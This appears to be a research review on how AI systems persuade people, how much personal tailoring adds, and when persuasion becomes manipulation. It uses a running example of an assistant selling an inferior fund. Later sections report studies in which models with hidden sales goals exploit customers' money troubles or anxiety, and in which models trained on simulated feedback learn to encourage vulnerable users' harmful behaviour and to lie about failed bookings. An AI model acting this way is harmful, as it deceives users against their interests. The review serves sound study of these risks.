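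Advertisers have long adapted their messages to each country's cultural values. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues note that American advertisements commonly appeal to individualistic values and Korean ones to collectivistic values. An ordinary Korean advertisement already fits many of its viewers, so tailoring adds less. Tailoring should help more with people whose values differ from the majority's, because the standard message is more likely to leave them unpersuaded or even offend them.

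Culture may also affect whether emotional or factual appeals persuade better. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* pooled 133 samples from 22 countries, with about 29,000 participants. Emotional appeals were relatively more effective than factual ones in collectivistic societies, while the two worked about equally well in individualistic ones. This gives a seller a reason to write differently for different countries, but it doesn't show which appeal would work better on a particular customer.

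Guessing a person's values from their culture can easily go wrong. Many Americans hold more collectivistic than individualistic values, despite their country's reputation. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues add that tailoring to ethnicity works less well for people who have adopted another culture's ways, and that stressing citizenship could antagonise a member of a separatist movement. A chatbot that inferred a user's values only from the language they write in would risk the same mistakes, but it would have better evidence if it remembered what they had said about their family.

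### Matching compared with other ways to persuade

Writers of persuasive messages also make many other choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed meta-analyses of 30 such choices, covering 1,149 studies. The better option's average advantage was usually small, with a median of about r = .10. The prediction intervals typically included both positive and negative values, so the option that was better on average could do worse in a new study. This was true even after accounting for the conditions in which an option was supposed to work best.

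The table puts the main averages on the same scale, using the conversion above.

| Comparison | r | d | Chance that the first reader is more persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched against conflicting message (Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, 2022) | .30 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Matched against all comparison messages (same review) | .20 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Matched against generic message (same review) | .17 | 0.35 | 60% |
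| Culturally tailored cancer messages (Huang and Shen) | .12 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Better against worse option, typical design choice (O'Keefe and Hoeken) | .10 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Tailored printed health messages (Noar and colleagues) | .07 | 0.15 | 54% |

Matching to motives looks stronger than the typical design choice, roughly twice as strong on the overall average, but it is just as unreliable from one message to the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that a small difference between two messages doesn't mean persuasion is weak, because two excellent messages may both persuade most of their readers.

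Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which participants read what the researchers gave them. In real advertising, people scroll past, and platforms decide who sees what. Matz and colleagues studied matched advertising on social media in a 2017 paper, but Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left it out of their meta-analysis. It had so many observations that it would have outweighed the other studies, and the groups that saw different advertisements were so unequal in size that the assignment didn't look random. If the groups differed from the start, a difference in their responses may have had little to do with matching.

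Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found in 59 randomised experiments that political advertisements had small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. When an advertisement affects most people by about the same small amount, a campaign gains little from choosing who sees it. A message written for one person might have a larger effect, and AI systems have made such messages cheap enough to test.

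Researchers have long doubted whether matching is worth the trouble of assessing people and writing several messages. The owner of an AI assistant that already knows its users and writes messages for free can profit from a much smaller effect. Suppose the assistant recommends Fund B to a million people, and matching raises the share who buy from 10% to 11%. That corresponds to an r of less than .02, under a tenth of the average in the 2022 meta-analysis. With a €200 commission on each sale, the owner would earn an extra €2 million, and the 10,000 additional buyers would together have about €79 million less after 20 years than if they had chosen Fund A.

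## How much personal tailoring adds to AI persuasion

To find out whether personal data helps sell Fund B, the assistant's owner would have to compare the family message with an equally good generic message from the same model, of the same length and format. Many experiments on AI persuasion make other comparisons, which don't isolate the effect of personal data. Comparing a chatbot with no message tests whether AI can persuade people, and comparing a conversation with a fixed text tests whether being able to answer objections helps.

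### Results that mix tailoring with something else

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) sums up two years of research by a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. This result doesn't show whether tailoring helps, since a model might beat the experts while using the same arguments for everyone.

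People often confuse the effect of personal tailoring with the effect of using an AI instead of a human when they cite a 2025 debate study by Salvi and colleagues. GPT-4 received demographic information about its opponent, and the main result was an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. Starting from even odds, that makes 1.812 to 1, or a 64% chance of being the more persuasive side. Meguellati and colleagues describe this as a gain over human debaters, as does *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to hidden bodily signals. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) instead cites it as a gain over a persuader that had no personal data. GPT-4 differs from a human debater in many ways besides having demographic information about the opponent, so the 81.2% combines the effect of that information with the effects of the other differences.

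*Successive Training Stages* has a similar limitation. Participants gave their age, education and politics, and described in their own words a value that mattered to them. Most then read a persuasive text tailored to these answers, while the control group read an untailored, neutral text. The study can compare differently trained models, because every model tailored in the same way, but it can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of persuasive text in general, because no group read a persuasive text without tailoring.

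*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) mentions another example, a 2024 preprint in which people gave more to charity after a personalised chat with a model than after an unpersonalised one. But the unpersonalised chat was about an unrelated topic, so any reasonable request for money would probably have raised more than it did.

Setting these designs aside leaves less evidence than public worry would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. Two earlier papers compared tailored and untailored AI text, but their results conflicted. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants and found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles did better than unmatched ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested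 political messages on 8,587 people and found little gain from tailoring. Both papers used models that developers have long since replaced, so they are mainly useful for showing how the debate began.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a test large enough to separate the effects. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, but a February 2026 correction to the version published in *Science* revised that count.

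Some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of talking with the AI. GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points with the fixed message and about 10 with a conversation, a difference of 2.94 points. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The researchers also gave some models personal information, in three ways:

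1. They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
2. They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine facts such as age, gender and party.
3. They trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade this particular person, using all of the same information, and had it choose among candidate replies.

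Averaged over the three methods, personal information added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The gain is probably real, but it would only raise a conversation's persuasive effect from 9 points to about 9.4.

Other changes mostly did much more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
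| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of many replies, in models from commercial developers | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of many replies, in open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation in place of a fixed text | 2.94 to 3.60 |
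| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two rows about choosing replies describe a form of post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to produce text. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor picked one. This raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A seller with modest resources could try the same method, with a predictor of sales instead of opinion change.

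### More facts, less accuracy

The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

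The claims also became less accurate. Across the whole study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of claims were more accurate than not. For that version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that a setup combining everything that worked best would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16% for the average setup.

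Lying doesn't necessarily persuade better. In one condition, the researchers told a large model to make facts up, and it became less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts may run out of good ones. That seems plausible, but AISI leaves the question to future research.

So in the fund case, the seller's most effective pitch may have little to do with the children. An assistant that gave the user a long list of figures about Fund B's managers, holdings and past returns might sell more than one that talked about family. Noggle would count some of that as manipulation too, because enough trivia can distract the user from the fee.

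### What the small effect leaves open

One of the eight strategies in the study was moral reframing, which is closer to value-matching than tailoring based on demographic facts is. Models told to use it were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral language may have displaced the facts that persuaded people. Or the models may have guessed people's values wrong, since they often had only a few minutes of conversation to go on. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that AI persuades best by appealing to people's morals.

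The 0.43 figure compares models that had personal information with models that didn't, but all of them could adapt during the conversation. If a participant complained about hospital waiting times, even a model without a profile could talk about waiting times from then on. The comparison therefore mostly measures the benefit of knowing things in advance. Some of the three-point advantage of conversation over fixed text may also come from tailoring during the conversation, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the extra facts that fit into nine minutes.

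The personal information was also limited to a political attitude, a short explanation and nine facts, whereas a commercial assistant may hold a year of someone's questions about money, illness and children. More data might not help much in politics, where a persuader can already learn most of what matters from people's stated reasons. It might help more with the choice of a savings fund, since a user could have mentioned worries about tuition months earlier.

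### The same arguments in a different style

*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on two experiments by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues, with nearly 3,700 American adults. A language model argued against participants' original views on immigration in one experiment and on what schools should teach in the other. Some participants read the strongest general paragraph the model could write, and others read a paragraph it had adapted to their demographic details. The rest of the treated participants had a six-turn conversation with the model, either a debate or a motivational interview, a therapy technique that uses questions to help people persuade themselves.

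Attitudes shifted by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored paragraph nor the conversations did better than the general paragraph, and the motivational interview was often the least effective.

This result is compatible with a gain of 0.43 points, because the experiments were too small to detect an effect that small. Suppose the 3,700 people were split evenly between the two experiments and among five groups in each, giving 370 per group. Also suppose that scores had a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's starting views. The standard error of the difference between two groups would be 15 × √(2/370) ≈ 1.1 points. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.2 points either way, about five times the effect in the British study.

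The finding on conversation is harder to reconcile with the British study's. Argyle's team checked that the core facts and claims were the same in every group, so the conversations differed from the paragraph mainly in presentation. In the British study, longer conversations could include more facts. If facts account for most of the persuasion, holding them constant would remove most of conversation's advantage. This is only a likely explanation, because the studies also differed in topics, models and countries.

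The same check limits what the experiments can show about tailoring, because holding the claims constant left the model little to adapt beyond its wording and emphasis. A seller can also show different facts to different people, as Mitchell's candidate Peter does when he gives each voter only the arguments likely to work on them. Argyle's results don't measure how persuasive that would be.

### Value-matched conversations about transgender rights

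For *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a questionnaire on five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) in November 2024. They then randomly assigned 2,877 of them either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. Over about six exchanges, the chatbot matched its arguments to each person's answers. It raised unequal legal protection with people who cared about fairness and cited medical associations to people who respected authority. When one participant said they wouldn't hire a transgender person, the chatbot appealed to the sanctity of human life and the dignity of each person.

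Immediately after the conversation, the chatbot group's warmth towards transgender people was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the control group's, or about 4 points higher after adjusting for differences between the groups. Across all measures, the effects ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (12.2%) than the control group (1.5%), which could have inflated the measured effects if people annoyed by the chatbot left, but the effects remained when the researchers adjusted for dropout.

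A week later, the differences on three of the four measures had shrunk. The difference in warmth was down to 3.8 points before adjustment and less than 2 after. None of the adjusted effects was still statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. However, more than half of the participants hadn't come back, so the second round had too few people to distinguish a weak lasting effect from none.

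Crabtree and colleagues point out that they can't isolate the effect of the moral matching because they had no untailored chatbot for comparison. In the transcripts, they found that closer matches tended to go with larger changes of mind. This is suggestive at best, because someone who is already half-persuaded may talk more openly about their values, which makes it easier for the chatbot to match them.

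The chatbot's instructions combined moral reframing with steps from deep canvassing, a method in which campaigners talk with voters at length and without judging them. In the British study, both strategies did worse than a plain request to be persuasive, so an untailored chatbot with a good stock of facts might have matched or beaten this one.

In one transcript the chatbot also wrote, "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness". Rawls allowed people to argue from values they don't hold only if they said so, but the chatbot's wording implies that it holds these values.

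### Appeals for money

Two experiments by Caffier and colleagues come closer to the comparison a seller needs. Each participant saw six social media posts for real American cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people the other half. For each source, one post was generic, one suited the participant's profile and one suited nearly the opposite profile. An older, religious, conservative man, for example, might see a post meant for a young, secular, liberal woman. The experiments sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Strictly speaking, this is targeting, because everyone in a group could get the same posts.

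In the first experiment, with 658 people, the matching posts raised no more money than the generic ones, and the mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, the matching posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, the generic ones 11.1% and the mismatched ones 11.0%. The matching posts therefore raised only about a quarter of a cent more per post than the generic ones, but this was a 23% increase.

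It isn't clear that the gain in the second experiment came from AI. The figures pool human and AI posts, and the GPT-4.5 posts were reused from the first experiment, while the human posts were new. The new writers wrote their matching posts for people like themselves, with $10 prizes for the ten most effective posts. The gain may have come from how well they knew their audience. However, the researchers found no significant difference in how well matching worked for human and AI posts.

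Participants' ratings of the AI posts don't show a benefit from matching either. In the second experiment, they rated the persuasiveness of the generic posts at 4.94 out of 7 and the matching ones at 4.93, but the mismatched ones at only 4.55.

*Sensed but Not Told* describes other studies that varied the emotional language or apparent personality of chatbots asking for donations. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but didn't consistently affect donations. Asking people whether they liked a tailored message is therefore a poor way to measure its effect on what they do.

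### Advertisements for a phone

Meguellati and colleagues tested one-line advertisements for an invented phone on 400 people. GPT-3.5 wrote one advertisement for people high in openness, a trait that includes curiosity and liking new ideas, and one for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset. Human experts had also written advertisements for these two groups. Each participant rated one advertisement on a five-point scale.

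Among people who saw the model's openness advertisement, those high in openness said they were more likely to buy the phone than the others did (4.14 against 3.69). Among people who saw the neuroticism advertisement, those high in neuroticism said they were less likely to buy it than the others did (3.77 against 4.15), although that difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that anxious people may become more cautious when an advertisement touches on their anxieties.

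These figures compare different readers of the same advertisement, with no generic advertisement for comparison. People high in openness might just like new phones. A better test would show both kinds of reader a matched and an unmatched advertisement.

When participants later saw all four advertisements side by side, 58% chose one of the two openness advertisements. A seller might therefore do better by showing everyone the most popular advertisement than by sorting customers into types and showing some of them a weaker one. The same team's second experiment, with 800 people, used no personal information. Participants chose between advertisements written by humans and AI advertisements based on general principles, such as citing experts, and 59.1% preferred the AI version.

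### Guessing a person's values

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the model information about what people valued. Crabtree and colleagues supplied answers to a questionnaire, and Caffier and colleagues supplied a profile. A commercial assistant usually has to infer people's values, and the donation experiments show that wrong inferences can make an appeal less effective.

If tailoring gains g when the guess is right and loses l when it is wrong, it helps on average only when the share of right guesses is above l / (g + l). For example, if a right guess adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 3, the assistant has to be right more than 75% of the time. In the second donation experiment, g was about zero when measured by ratings of the AI posts, so no level of accuracy would have been enough. When measured by the money given, l was almost zero, so tailoring would have helped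 on average at nearly any level of accuracy. These are extreme cases because the mismatched profiles were about as wrong as possible, and a real assistant will more often get a person partly right.

AI agents are good at finding facts about people. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents write dossiers on consenting volunteers from publicly searchable online sources. On intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, the agents did as well as professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median guess was that a person would have needed 30 hours to compile one. One agent worked out a home address from the letters and numbers in a family's email domain. Another found that a volunteer's relationship had overlapped with the previous one, an infidelity the volunteer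 had thought was well hidden.

So an assistant can know something about even a new user with no chat history. But knowing that someone has three children and lives in a village is different from knowing how they weigh family against thrift. To test whether a model can infer such priorities, researchers could ask people to fill in a values questionnaire and have the model predict their answers from old conversations. They would also need to compare its predictions with a baseline that assumes everyone gives the average answer. Most people care about their families, so an assistant that assumed this of every user would usually be right without having learned anything about them individually. Tailoring may add so little partly because a good generic message already appeals to the values that most people share.

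### Culture and stereotypes

A model given only a person's group has to rely on stereotypes to guess the person's other traits. In the donation experiments, GPT-4.5 had to infer what people cared about from a short description of the audience, such as "young, female, religious, left-wing". Its inferences could be accurate for the group on average but wrong for many of its members.

The same applies to a model that adapts its arguments to a user's country or language. The experiments with American and British participants can't show how well it would do this elsewhere, and humans wrote the culturally tailored cancer messages that had a modest advantage. A useful experiment would include people whose values differ from those typical of their country. Cultural and personal tailoring would then lead to different messages, and researchers could see which one persuades better and which one offends.

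### Why the results differ

In older experiments with human-written messages, matched messages beat generic ones by about 0.35 standard deviations. If attitudes in the British study had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, then 0.43 points is less than 0.02 standard deviations, about a twentieth as much.

Part of the reason is probably that when a strong model writes the best generic message it can, tailoring has less left to improve. Argyle's team and Hackenburg's both compared tailored messages with strong generic ones. The format may matter too. An appeal to family can make up most of a one-line advertisement, but it is a small part of a nine-minute conversation full of facts.

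Tailoring may also add little in politics because people have often heard the arguments before, and reasons that persuade one voter tend to persuade others. The older research found that matching worked better for consumer products than for health. The openness advertisement fits that pattern, though it is only one advertisement for a phone. The result of 0.43 in politics may therefore not hold for funds, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

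The choice of trait may also matter, since appealing to openness seemed to help, while appealing to neuroticism may have hurt. Age and gender are weak clues to what a person values, so a test that relies on them may find little effect even if values matter a great deal. Crabtree's chatbot had much better information, but it wasn't compared with an untailored one.

### One percentage point across ten million users

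A small average effect can still change many people's positions if the audience is large. Suppose a company's assistant talks to ten million people about a policy and tailoring raises their average support by one point out of 100. The number who change sides depends on how opinions are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 1% of people sit within a point below the midpoint, so about 100,000 would cross it. If most people are near one end or the other, far fewer would. Under the even spread, the 0.43-point effect from the British study would move about 43,000 people across the midpoint, while telling the model to use facts would move about 229,000.

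With ten million users, ten times as many as in the earlier example, a one-percentage-point increase in sales would mean 100,000 more buyers of Fund B and about €790 million lost over 20 years. But a one-point change in attitude doesn't necessarily change purchases by one point. The correlation between how persuasive people found a post and how much they gave was only .34 in the first donation experiment and .38 in the second.

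An average also doesn't show who was persuaded. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that a tenth of people shifted by 4.3 points and the rest not at all. These outcomes are worth about the same to a seller but are very different for users, particularly if the tenth who shifted were anxious, lonely or recently bereaved.

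## Whether AI persuaders give sound reasons or exploit weaknesses

Two assistants could shift users' opinions by the same ten points, one by comparing fees and the other by making people feel like bad parents. Only the second approach looks like manipulation, so we need to examine what AI persuaders write and why it works, as well as how much it changes opinions.

### Persuading voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. They ran the experiment during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Afterwards, people were more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if their model had argued for that candidate rather than the rival. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points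 in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. This gap combines the effect of arguing for one candidate with the effect of arguing for the other. In Canada, for example, the model arguing for Mark Carney raised his share of stated votes by about 5 points between the start and end of the conversation.

In some of the Canadian and Polish conversations, the researchers told the models to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the rise in stated votes for Carney's rival, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5. It made no significant difference to stated votes for Carney or either Polish candidate, although asking people which candidate they would choose can miss smaller changes of opinion. Models that didn't personalise their arguments persuaded Polish voters about as well as those that did.

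Some of the models' claims were false, and in all three countries Lin and colleagues found more inaccurate claims from the models that argued for the candidate further to the right. The researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), worry about models spreading "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

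In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. On British policy questions, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts.

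The researchers also tested whether AI could raise money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and detected no remaining effect from either kind of conversation.

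The bonus was a small windfall, and canvassers usually talk to people rather than type. It is also unclear what made the AI so effective. The researchers had told it to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, but participants also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring emotion and for making them expect to regret not giving. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

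The methods that change people's opinions may differ from those that get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking with an AI about a real petition made people 12.8 points more likely to sign it. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

### Whether many facts make a good argument

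In the policy experiments, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. Participants also couldn't sense which claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (r = .05) with people's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

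Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the number of claims matters, each with different ethical implications. One is that each claim adds a little weight to the case. In that case people are responding to reasons, although some of the reasons are false.

A longer list of arguments may also persuade because it is more likely to include the one that a particular person cares about. An assistant that mentions fees, family, reputation and convenience will probably persuade a thrifty parent without knowing anything about them. This would help explain why personal data adds so little, and persuading people this way isn't obviously wrong if the claims are true.

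The third explanation is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. This is a mistake when the speaker could have produced just as many for the other side. In the fund case, the evidential value of hearing 37 claims for Fund B depends on a ratio:

P(37 claims for Fund B | Fund B is better) / P(37 claims for Fund B | Fund B is worse)

The top of the ratio is the probability of hearing this many claims if Fund B is the better fund, and the bottom is the probability if it is the worse one. An assistant set up to sell Fund B will find 37 claims either way, so the ratio is close to 1 and the user learns almost nothing from the number of claims. The user can still learn from any claim that is true and relevant.

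A list of true claims can still mislead through what it leaves out. But the voters in the election experiments at least knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could discount what it said.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical choices about either purchases or emotional problems, such as personal conflicts. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. One group talked to a neutral AI assistant that tried to help them. A second group talked to an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third talked to one that had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm, urgency and guilt.

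In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives the neutral assistant's rate as 28.3% in its results section and 35.8% in its abstract, both much lower than 60%. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer version of the study, in which a hidden objective made the odds of choosing the inferior option five to eight times as high.

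The tactics didn't make people more likely to switch to a harmful option. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful, including 87% of those who got financial advice from the one without tactics. In that group, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose financial assistant used tactics.

No money was at stake, and the researchers screened out people whom the study might have distressed, so the results may not carry over to real purchases or the most vulnerable users. The neutral assistant also actively helped people. In the financial scenarios, participants switched to the best option in 32% of cases with the neutral assistant and in about 5% with the manipulative ones. Part of the gap therefore reflects good advice that the manipulative assistants withheld.

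*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), closely resembles the fund case. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less. People followed the chatbot in both cases, so their trust in it didn't depend on whether its advice was good.

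These experiments show how people respond when an assistant works against them, but not how readily commercial models would exploit a weakness. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then told it to promote the other. In each message, the customer either mentioned a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite.

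Fourteen models promoted the company's option, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or money troubles to do it. One airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials when it had no sales goal, but when it had one, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher. Like message 3, this presents something that matters to the person as a reason for an option when it is actually a reason against it.

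The models adapted their approach to each customer's difficulty. They offered anxious customers emotional relief, presented costs as savings to customers short of money, and flattered those who knew little about the subject. But one model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in no more than 2.1% of replies, which suggests that developers can prevent this behaviour. The customers were invented, each exchange was a single message and reply, and other language models did most of the judging. The study therefore doesn't show whether these attempts to exploit people work.

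### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of harm in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Process harm comes from the way someone is persuaded, for instance when a system exploits a bias or misrepresents information. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. In their view, manipulation always involves some process harm, even if it fails or leads to a good choice. Rational persuasion involves none, but it can still cause outcome harm, as when sound arguments for a healthier diet lead someone to develop an eating disorder.

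On this view, personalisation has "little inherent process harm". Giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break is good advice. But personalisation can make manipulation more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone.

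When the researchers asked the model to use manipulative techniques, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't ask. But the manipulative version was only about as persuasive as the other on policy, and in finance it did better on just one of four measures. Participants tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it disparaged other people or groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

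If guilt puts people off, message 4 might sell less of Fund B than message 2. The measure would also miss message 2, because the eight techniques counted in the experiment don't include cherry-picking, which the 2024 paper lists among the ways AI can persuade. A model could therefore score zero for manipulation while never mentioning the better fund.

### Models that learn whom to exploit

In the experiments so far, someone gave the model its aim. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model could learn to manipulate people from their feedback alone. They repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Most approved of sensible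 advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them.

Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the change. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but it had side effects. A booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead.

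The researchers simulated all the users, including the ones who rewarded harmful advice. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find such users during training, but it doesn't measure how common they are. A commercial assistant with millions of users could learn to do this even if only a small proportion of them rewarded harmful advice.

Later work suggests that user approval isn't the only cause of such behaviour. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured flattery at each stage of training in three open models. Before any training on people's preferences, the models had learned to follow instructions and already showed at least 92% of the flattery measured after preference training. Preference training increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons. But flattering everyone is different from singling out vulnerable users, and the models'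 preference data wasn't live feedback from the people they were talking to.

Training on sales could have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers and told the models to stay truthful. Sales rose by 6.3%, but deceptive marketing also rose by 14.0%. This makes it more plausible that a developer who rewarded only sales of Fund B would get deceptive messages without asking for them.

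### Changing the values themselves

An assistant that appeals to a person's values may also change them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, then discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot a week later. One version of the chatbot always argued from moral rules, and the other for the best overall consequences.

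Each chatbot moved people towards its own outlook. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, when people judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, such shifts also affected people's views of public policies.

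Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they had reached with the chatbot. A stronger test would use new dilemmas at the end.

People often change their moral views after hearing a good argument, and that isn't manipulation in itself. But judging an appeal by the user's own values works only if the assistant hasn't already changed them. If months of conversation with the assistant had convinced the user that good parents buy prestigious products, message 3 would fit the user's values perfectly. A fairer test would use the values the user held before the assistant began to influence them, or would still hold after learning what the assistant stood to gain.

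### Manipulation or effective persuasion

The findings count as manipulation on some accounts and not on others:

| Finding | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election chatbots | Mostly no | Where claims misled people | Arguably |
| AI fundraiser | Not shown | Not shown | Arguably |
| Assistants with a hidden aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models using customers' difficulties | Often | Yes, if it works | Yes |
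| Models trained on simulated approval | Probably | Yes, if it works | Yes |
| Chatbots with a moral outlook | Unclear | Not shown | Arguably |

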